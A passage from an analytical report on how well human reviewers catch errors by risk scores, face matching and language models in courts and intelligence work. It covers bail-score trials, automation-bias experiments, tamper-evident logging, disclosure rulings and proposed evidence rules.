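Gaube and colleagues warn that people who leave a task to AI get less practice at it and may lose the expertise they need to check the result. They add that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) also consider passive monitoring insufficient and argue for compulsory human checks at set points, but they offer no data on how well such checks work.

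### Two trials of a bail score

Some of the best field evidence comes from the Public Safety Assessment, a score that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. It uses the person's age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a risk of violence. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation to release the person without bail or to impose conditions such as cash bail.

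In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) is an earlier analysis of the same trial.

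A second trial, in four Utah counties, covers 9,855 first arrests. There the judges decided from the file without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report the results and acknowledge partial funding from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the score's development. The agreement rates below follow from the two papers' figures:

| | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
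|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and score agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

The Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the score when the two disagreed, while the Utah judges were far harsher. Yet showing judges the score raised their agreement with it by about six percentage points in both places. The judges didn't accept the recommendations automatically. In Dane County, showing the score removed just under a fifth of the disagreement that would otherwise have occurred.

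More agreement is an improvement only if the score is right, and that is hard to find out. If a judge sets bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. The Dane County trial avoids this problem by comparing a group whose judge saw the score with a group whose judge did not. Suppose there are 1,000 arrestees in each group, and *N* of them would behave well if released. Random assignment makes *N* roughly equal in both groups, although nobody knows its value. If the judge releases 600 of these *N* people without the score and 610 with it, the number who get unnecessary bail falls from *N* − 600 to *N* − 610, a reduction of ten whatever *N* is. Court records show the opposite error, releasing somebody who then offends.

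Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the score was available. They estimated that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, with a particularly large difference for non-white arrestees. The judge therefore avoided many of the score's harshest mistakes, but did about as well without seeing it. Even showing the score only in the most suitable cases would have lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

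The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama3, an open-source language model. It too set unnecessary bail more often than the judge, and it made more errors overall. Llama3 is an old model and had only a short list of facts, so a current model with the full case file might do better.

The Utah paper raises a harder question about what counts as an error. A risk score predicts what a person will do if released, but doesn't estimate whether bail would change that behavior. One defendant may offend with or without bail, while another with the same score would offend only if released without it. A judge who treats them differently may be right both times. Imai and colleagues show that how useful the score seems also depends on values. The more weight one gives to the burden of bail on the defendant, the better the score looks, because it made harsh judges somewhat more lenient.

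### When judges overrule a score

Two older American studies looked at what happened when courts began using risk scores routinely. Both are observational, so they can't separate the scores' effect from other changes as cleanly as a randomised trial could.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores. These decisions were mistakes if judged only as predictions of reoffending, but many judges also consider young people less to blame for what they do, which the scores don't measure.

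In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without a cash payment the recommended default for people with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for comparable white defendants. Human review can therefore add its own bias. Any single override may look reasonable, so a court can find the pattern only by recording overrides and comparing them across many cases.

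### Wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to the face search on the port picture. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare a partly hidden aircraft with a set of identifying features. After they answered, an adviser recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

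People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits. The lower figure for the most knowledgeable group is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, since about half the advice was right.

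Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

The 45% is weak evidence of distrust, because the comparison seems to include people who were right from the start and got advice that agreed with them. They had nothing to change, but would count as having rejected right advice. The paper describes the 1,592 trials in the comparison as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but that is roughly the number of trials with AI advice of any kind. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 1,560.

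The paper's statistical model gives a cadet an 8.3% chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, and a civilian an 18.2% chance. Even these figures can't be converted directly into catch rates, because a participant who misidentified the aircraft in the same way as the AI kept a wrong answer without having followed the AI's advice. This probably happened often among the civilians, who got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets.

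The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. For the civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the cadets' better judgment, but they can't prove it. The civilians had also taken the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people.

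### Reports of 20-second checks

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* described Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Its article cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

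The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

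That explanation shifts responsibility from the reviewer to the commander and is consistent with a very short review. If commanders accept a 10% error rate, an officer has little reason to search for errors. The army's denial describes the system's purpose and what the rules require, but doesn't establish how long officers spent reviewing each file. Logs showing when each officer opened and approved a file could help settle this. If the magazine's account is right, the check could catch a woman listed by mistake but would miss almost any case in which one man was mistaken for another.

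### Why language models may be harder to check

Much less is known about how often judges and intelligence analysts catch a language model's errors in real work. Reviewers missed errors in the two draft orders that US judges withdrew in 2025, but we can't calculate a catch rate from these cases because nobody outside those chambers knows how many other errors the staff had caught.

Catch rates are likely to be lower than in the aircraft experiments, where participants could compare the picture with a guide and, in the easier rounds, could see enough to find the right answer. A model's invented quotation looks like a real one until somebody opens the source. An explanation from the model may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

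Psychologists call it an error of commission when a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when a reviewer fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, so their figures don't cover cases in which a tool fails to find a relevant report.

A more accurate tool won't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a tool gets 200 of 10,000 outputs wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, leaving 60. If a new version gets only 100 wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches 40%, 60 errors still remain. In that case, the agency gains no accuracy from the better tool unless it also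 adjusts the review.

### What a second reviewer adds

An agency might respond by adding another reviewer. The number of errors left is then

*E* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂),

where *E* is the number of wrong outputs, *c*₁ the first reviewer's catch rate, and *c*₂ the second reviewer's catch rate for the errors that the first one missed. With 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, the results are:

| Review | Errors caught | Errors left |
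|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 140 | 60 |
| Plus an independent reviewer who also catches 70% | 182 | 18 |
| Plus a reviewer with similar blind spots, who catches 35% of the remainder | 161 | 39 |

The second reviewer is useful in both cases, but she finds twice as many errors when she works independently, 42 instead of 21. She should therefore work without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, as in the EU's two-person check on face matches.

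The second reviewer would find it hard to stay alert, because her job is duller than the first reviewer's. The first found one error in about every 71 outputs. The second has to read the other 9,860 and will find one in about every 235 if she is independent of the first, or one in about every 470 if she isn't.

The first reviewer may also become less careful if she expects somebody else to catch her mistakes. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between its two designated overseers. If the first reviewer's catch rate falls to 50%, she leaves 100 errors. A second reviewer with similar blind spots reduces them to 65, still more than the 60 left by one careful reviewer. On these figures, two reviewers miss more errors than one careful reviewer once the first reviewer's catch rate falls below about 54%.

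In practice, an agency doesn't know the total number of errors, but it can estimate it by having two people review the same outputs separately and checking how much their findings overlap. Suppose each reviewer finds 140 errors, and 98 of these are the same. The second reviewer has then found 70% of the first one's errors. If she also found 70% of all errors, her 140 imply a total of 140 / 0.7 = 200.

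This method underestimates the number of missed errors when reviewers share blind spots, because their high agreement makes the review look more complete than it is. In the example, 119 errors would appear on both reviewers' lists, and the calculation would give a total of about 165. The agency would conclude that the two had missed about four errors when they had missed 39.

### Does weak review make a bad tool acceptable?

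In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that the usual oversight rules can do more harm than good. Many of the policies allow an agency to use a questionable tool as long as a person supervises it, but people often can't provide the supervision the policy assumes. The rule then makes the tool seem safe, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

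Green argues that an agency should have to show that a tool is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the agency's case before it adopts the tool.

Human reviewers may be better at catching errors than some argue. In the aircraft experiment, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice, so performance can differ greatly between groups, and training might improve it. In Dane County, the judge made better decisions than the score alone would have produced.

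Green proposes keeping the judge and dropping the tool if the agency can't justify it. The Dane County results give that option some support, because the judge made about as many errors with the score as without it. Unless the score has some other benefit, such as consistency between courts, the county could reasonably stop using it.

Oversight doesn't have to depend on one person checking one output. Gaube and colleagues describe further layers of oversight, in which developers look for faults across many cases and compliance staff enforce legal duties. A judge in Kentucky might not notice that she overrides recommendations more often for Black defendants, but someone reviewing a year of her decisions could. This approach addresses Green's doubts about the lone reviewer and is consistent with much of his case for institutional checks.

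Besides catching errors, a judge can listen to the defendant, consider circumstances that the tool ignores and explain her reasons. These abilities are good grounds for keeping judges even if a machine predicts better, but they do little to justify buying the machine.

Green's objection is strongest when an agency relies on the reviewer to justify the tool. If officials admit that a face-matching system is often wrong but defend it because an analyst checks every match, they should have to state the measured share of wrong matches that the analyst catches. Without that figure, they don't know how many wrong matches get through.

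### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Four changes could make review stronger. The evidence for them is thinner than their frequent appearance in official advice might suggest:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the output | The machine's answer shapes the reviewer's own | Indirect, from experiments | Doesn't work for searches too large to do by hand |
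| Plant test errors | Nobody knows the catch rate | Airport security uses a similar method, but little is known about courts or intelligence work | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Check a random sample in depth | Reviewers miss kinds of error that nobody expected | Audits sometimes find such faults | A small sample contains few errors |
| Limit the workload | Reviewers lack time | Mostly argument | Needs more staff or fewer outputs |

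Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's has the most support from research. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the output independently. Their own participants all answered before they saw any advice, and most resisted it when it was wrong. But no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of answering first. People may also stick to their first answer when the machine is right, which could cause many errors if the tool is much more accurate than they are.

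A court could easily test this remedy by having the judge record a provisional decision, look at the score and then record a final decision. After a few hundred cases, the court would know how often she changed her decision after seeing the score, and in which direction. It would still need random assignment, as in Dane County, to find out whether the changes were improvements.

An agency can measure a catch rate most directly by planting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers find. If they catch 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could easily lie between 57% and 83%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to between 64% and 76%. The planted errors should include wrong names, misread sources and missing reports, because a reviewer may be good at finding one kind and bad at finding another.

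The software has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. Courts should be especially careful, since unreviewed drafts have reached the public docket before. It would be safer to test reviewers with old or invented case files than to put a false citation into a live order.

In a random deep check, a second person takes a few finished outputs and repeats the work from the original sources. This can find faults that nobody thought to plant. Justice Department reviewers found the FBI's unrecorded participants filter in a similar way, during an office visit. But deep checks are a poor way to measure the error rate when errors are rare. If 60 of 9,860 approved outputs are wrong, a 5% sample will contain about three of them, and roughly one sample in 20 will contain none. A single clean sample therefore doesn't prove that an agency's reviewers catch everything.

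Little direct evidence supports workload limits, but the arithmetic does. Checking 10,000 outputs takes about 1,667 hours at ten minutes each and 56 hours at 20 seconds each. An agency with only 400 hours can check 2,400 outputs for the full ten minutes or all 10,000 for less than two and a half minutes each. It would usually do better to produce fewer outputs, or to reserve the full check for those that could lead to an arrest or a strike and tell readers that the rest are unchecked.

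Capping the number of outputs per reviewer works better than setting a minimum time per output, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Managers also have to stop rewarding speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI output quickly instead of examining it.

An agency that can adopt only one of these measures should probably start with planted errors. If its reviewers catch 95%, it may not need the others. If they catch 30%, it can try a lower workload or a provisional judgment and repeat the test to see if the rate rises.

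## Records, disclosure and challenge in court

An agency can use a catch rate to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss on average. A man arrested because of one of those errors has to find it in his own case, usually months later and with help from people who never saw the tool in use. He can do that only if someone kept the right records and a court lets him see them.

### What the record has to hold

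Take Hall's claim about the meeting in Rotterdam, which a language model had made out of a report of a plan. An outsider who wanted to re-examine it would need seven things:

| Record | In the Rotterdam case | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| User and authority | Hall's name, her role and the investigation she was working on | Whether she had the right to search |
| Input | Her exact question and the standing instructions to the model | Whether the wording presupposed the answer |
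| Sources retrieved | The two reports, in the version the tool read | Whether they support the claim |
| Model version and settings | The version number, the randomness setting and any score threshold | Whether earlier test results apply |
| Raw output | The summary that reported a meeting | Where the error began |
| Human edits | Hall's rewrite of the meeting as a "roughly even chance" | Whether a person or the model added a statement |
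| Approver and reasons | Pruitt's name, the time and her note | Whether she tested the claim or only signed it |

The record should be kept for as long as anyone can challenge the result, which may be longer than the EU's six-month minimum for logs. The record is also sensitive because it contains the names of everyone the tool found, including people of no interest to the investigation, so access to it needs the same limits as access to the data.

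### Why nobody can simply run the model again

An agency might hope to save storage by keeping only the question and asking it again if a court wants the answer. With a language model this doesn't work reliably. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

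*T* is a setting called temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and each draw affects all the later ones. Suppose a summary has 40 points where two wordings are possible, and at each one the software has a 95% chance of drawing the same wording as before. The chance of getting the same text again is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but the output can still vary because computers round numbers as they add. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Companies process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can change which one the software takes.

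Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

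An agency can therefore repeat a run exactly, but only if it preserves the model, its instructions, every document the model searched and the way the arithmetic was done. Preserving all of this costs much more than storing a page of text. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run.

Rerunning the model helps show how often it makes a particular mistake. If 30 of 100 reruns turn the Rotterdam plan into a meeting, the tool has a serious fault. Even if none do, the original summary may still have contained the mistake, and only the stored text can show whether it did.

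### A log that reveals tampering

A court also has to trust that nobody has rewritten the log. Engineers can make changes visible with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint *h* from the new entry *e* and the fingerprint before it:

*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃).

For a toy version, give each entry a number, multiply the previous fingerprint by seven, add the entry's number and keep the last three digits. Suppose Webb, the administrator, lowers the face-match threshold to 0.70 and later wants the log to show 0.80:

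| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint with 0.80 in entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hall searches for the phone number ending in 471 | 471 | 471 | 471 |
| 2. Webb sets the threshold to 0.70 | 70 | 367 | 377 |
| 3. Pruitt approves lead 812 | 812 | 381 | 451 |

If Webb changes only the entry, anybody who repeats the calculation gets 377 instead of the 367 in the log. He could easily get around this toy rule by finding another change that gives the same three digits. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

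But if Webb controls the whole log, he can also recalculate the later fingerprints, leaving a consistent log that ends in 451. An auditor can catch him only if she already has a copy of the original final fingerprint, 381. She also needs that copy to notice if he deletes the last entry, because the first two still form a valid chain. Someone other than the administrator whose actions are recorded should therefore keep the log, on a system where Webb's software can add entries but not alter them. The keeper should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the agency. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in 1991, and the company that grew out of their work printed its fingerprints in the *New York Times*.

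A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when somebody wrote it, or that the software never wrote an entry, as with the FBI's participants filter. The best protection against missing entries is a database that writes the entry before it releases any result.

### Getting to see a face match

In a criminal trial, a challenge starts with disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery. Under the US Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the defendant. How much of an AI tool this rule covers is still in dispute.

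*State v. Arteaga* was one of the first appellate rulings on whether defendants are entitled to information about face recognition software used in their cases. After an armed robbery at a phone shop in Hudson County, New Jersey, in 2019, police ran a surveillance camera image through the software, which returned a mugshot of Francisco Arteaga. Two eyewitnesses identified him. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that the police had little other evidence and that Arteaga, who is from Queens, said he had never been to New Jersey. The trial judge refused to order disclosure about the software, and the appeal court reversed that decision (Mawla, 2023).

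According to Bloomberg Law's *Suspect nabbed by facial recognition wins right to inspect tech*, the state had to turn over the software's design data, source code and algorithms because they could help Arteaga contest the eyewitness identifications. The software bears on those identifications because it finds people who look like the robber, and a witness may then pick the same man for the same resemblance.

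A lineup identification can be much weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his looks. Suppose a witness picks out a guilty suspect 80% of the time. She picks out an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police suspected him for a reason unrelated to his looks, but 60% of the time if software chose him for his looks. If the chance that the suspect was guilty was 25% before the lineup, a positive identification raises it to 73% if police suspected him for an unrelated reason, but only to 31% if software chose him.

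With a full record, a defence expert could test the match. She could find out whether police had edited the picture before the search, where Arteaga ranked among the candidates and who else was on the list. She could rerun the picture through the same version of the software, which should normally give the same scores if the collection of mugshots hasn't changed. She could also measure the software's error rate on equally poor pictures of people whose identity she knows. She would probably learn more from this than from the source code, because a modern face matcher's behaviour depends mostly on millions of numbers learned from training pictures.

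Route Fifty calls Arteaga's victory hollow. Delay alone could make it hollow, because the ruling came roughly four years after the robbery, and a defendant in jail may accept a plea offer before any expert has seen the software.

Prosecutors tried to narrow the right in the case of Tybear Miles, whom a grand jury charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. An informant had watched surveillance footage and identified two people by their nicknames. Police ran a face search, found a mugshot of Miles and showed it to the informant, who recognised him. New Jersey argued that the search was irrelevant because the informant's tips would have led police anyway to three other witnesses, none of whom had seen a picture from the software. If that argument succeeded, prosecutors could avoid disclosure in many cases where a person later confirmed the software's choice.

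In January 2025 the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) let the disclosure order stand because the state admitted that it had used face matching. The New Jersey Supreme Court then took the case, *State v. Tybear Miles*, and decided it unanimously on 24 June 2026 in an opinion by Fasciale (2026). New Jersey lawyers therefore have to read *Arteaga* together with the newer ruling on how much a defendant can demand.

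Experts who use a language model for their own work may have to disclose their records too. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge ordered one side to produce its expert's AI prompts as part of her methodology, though the order is on hold until a district judge reviews it. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) also describes a Texas lawsuit over a fatal explosion, in which an expert for 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history midway through his deposition. He had asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M, but nobody can tell how much the chat history affected the verdict.

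### A risk score with a secret formula

Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its vendor treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how it weighted his answers and his record.

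In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using a risk score with a secret formula at sentencing did not violate the defendant's right to due process. The court reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the score and argue that it was wrong, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and that the score may not be the deciding factor. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

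Loomis can check the inputs and have an error corrected, such as an extra arrest in his file. But he can't tell how much the correction would lower his score, or whether the formula gives arrests too much weight. The warnings don't solve this, because a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge can let a jury hear an expert only after finding it more likely than not that the expert used enough data and reliable methods, and applied those methods properly. The rule covers AI output that an expert relies on, but it is less clear whether it covers the same output when the witness presenting it only ran the tool. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says, as an extreme example,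 that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

The committee that drafts the evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap, so that a party can't avoid the reliability test by leaving the expert at home. It published a first version in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the new draft:

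| | Version of August 2025 | Draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
| Exceptions | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |
| Is an expert necessary? | No | Ordinarily yes, to show the judge that the system is reliable, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances |
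| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule itself | Required |

Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge deciding whether a system's output is reliable would usually consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anybody can reproduce or audit the output. She would also ask whether independent evaluators had tested the system and whether the tests resembled the case at hand. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, she should normally exclude the result unless validation studies show a low error rate.

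Furman reports that the committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the published version, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that such evidence is already coming into cases. She gave the example of software that extracts data from a phone. A plain copy of the phone may need no expert, but if a party feeds the copy into an AI tool to infer who the key contacts are, the tool is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor, added that a judge could currently admit that kind of conclusion through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

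The Justice Department would prefer no new rule. Its representative said the problem had not yet arisen, and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611. Rule 611 lets a judge control how parties examine witnesses and present evidence, but it contains no test of reliability, so the defenders have the stronger argument on this point.

The objections to the rule's breadth are stronger. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that "machine-generated", read literally, could cover a computer printout. Trial lawyers worried about location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics feared that parties would have to hire costly technical experts, or that opponents would use the rule to cause delay. The new draft helps with printouts, but its definition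 of AI arguably covers a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's sales. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

The committee decided to question experts before publishing the new draft for comment. At the hearing on 15 October, they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the committee goes ahead, the rule can't take effect for years; in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated more than three.

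Ontario may act sooner. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), its Civil Rules Committee has asked the province's attorney general to approve rules for civil cases that would make parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts they used. An opponent would then have several of the seven records before any argument about reliability starts.

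### Matches that never reach the trial

Rule 707 would apply only to evidence that a party offers at trial. Police can use a face match to find a suspect, arrest him on other grounds and never mention the software to a jury. Many departments therefore call a match an "investigative lead" and tell officers not to treat it as an identification.

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit shows how little that label can achieve. Officers arrested him in January 2020 after the software wrongly matched his picture with one of a shoplifter. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawsuit alleged that a detective had misled the magistrate who issued the warrant by leaving out important facts, and that the city had no policy on face matching when police ran the search. Detroit adopted a policy later in 2019, but officers still arrested Williams despite the city's statement, quoted by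 the ACLU of Maryland, that a result was not "A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023, has also sued over a false match.

In June 2024 the city settled with Williams. It paid him $300,000, White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports, and accepted new rules without admitting liability. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main ones:

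- Police may not arrest anybody solely because of a face match, or because of a match and a photo lineup that directly followed it.
- They may not hold a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- They must audit every case since 2017 in which they used face matching to get an arrest warrant.

The lineup rule deals with the lookalike problem in Arteaga's case. A witness's identification of the software's candidate no longer counts as the second piece of evidence, so investigators have to find something that doesn't depend on the candidate's face, such as his phone's location.

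The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires the examiners who run the searches and the investigators who use the results to complete two forms, a lead report and a vetting report. These give a defence lawyer specific documents to request. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the policies the best in the nation, but they bind only Detroit's police.

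### Police reports that AI has drafted

Police also use AI to write reports. Axon's Draft One, for example, drafts a report from an officer's body camera recording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the technology hides which parts of the finished report the AI wrote, so an officer questioned about a false sentence could blame the software and nobody could check whether that was true.

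California addressed this in Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes the disclosure rule as the first of its kind in the United States, although EFF points to earlier legislation on such tools in Utah. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* contains four main duties:

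- The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the AI drew on.

The stored draft is the most valuable of these for a defendant. If the AI wrote that he reached for "an object" and the final report has "a gun", his lawyer can ask the officer why she changed it. The lawyer can't present the draft as the officer's own earlier statement, because by law it isn't one. That is fair to the officer, who may have corrected a mistake in the draft.

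The seven records include the model version, its settings and its instructions, which the law leaves out. The audit trail must identify the footage, but the law doesn't separately require the agency to keep that footage. The law defines AI as systems that write from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an ordinary chatbot into which an officer types her notes. Even so, most American defendants can't count on an audit trail, while under this law "these reports have an audit trail", as Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a statement published by the California State Senate.

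### When the record is secret

If an intelligence agency ran the search, the log itself may be secret, because it shows whom the agency watches and how. Courts in the United States and Britain then limit who may see it:

| Procedure | Who sees the secret record | What the defendant or claimant can test | What he can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal trial with classified material | The judge, the prosecution and sometimes defence lawyers with security clearance | The evidence that the jury sees | Material the judge lets the government withhold or summarise |
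| US challenge to intelligence surveillance | The judge and the government | The messages that prosecutors use against him | The reasons for the surveillance and the searches that led to him |
| English criminal trial | The judge and the prosecution | The evidence that the jury sees | Material the judge lets the prosecution withhold |
| British closed hearing | The judge, the government and a special advocate | The open part of the case and any summary of the rest | The closed evidence, even if it decides the case |

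The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs classified material in US criminal trials. It would apply to the agency's search log if the log were classified and the freight agent from the smuggling case went to trial.

1. The prosecutor may ask the judge, without the defence present, for permission to withhold the log, summarise it or admit certain facts instead.
2. The agent's lawyers must give notice of any classified information they expect to reveal.
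3. The judge holds a hearing, usually closed, on what they may use. The government can offer a substitute, but the judge may accept it only if it gives the agent "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
4. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still forbids disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charge or imposes a lesser penalty, such as excluding a witness.

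The first step is the riskiest for the agent, because the judge has to guess what would help the defence. A summary might truthfully state that a computer search had linked his number to the buyer's, but leave out the other 39 numbers the tool returned and the doubtful face match. His lawyers can explain their theory of the case to the judge in private, and she can use the seven records as a checklist for what the summary should include.

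The government can't show the jury secret evidence that it hides from the defendant. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to give jurors complete classified documents when the defendant had only redacted versions. The court still upheld the conviction because the other evidence was so strong.

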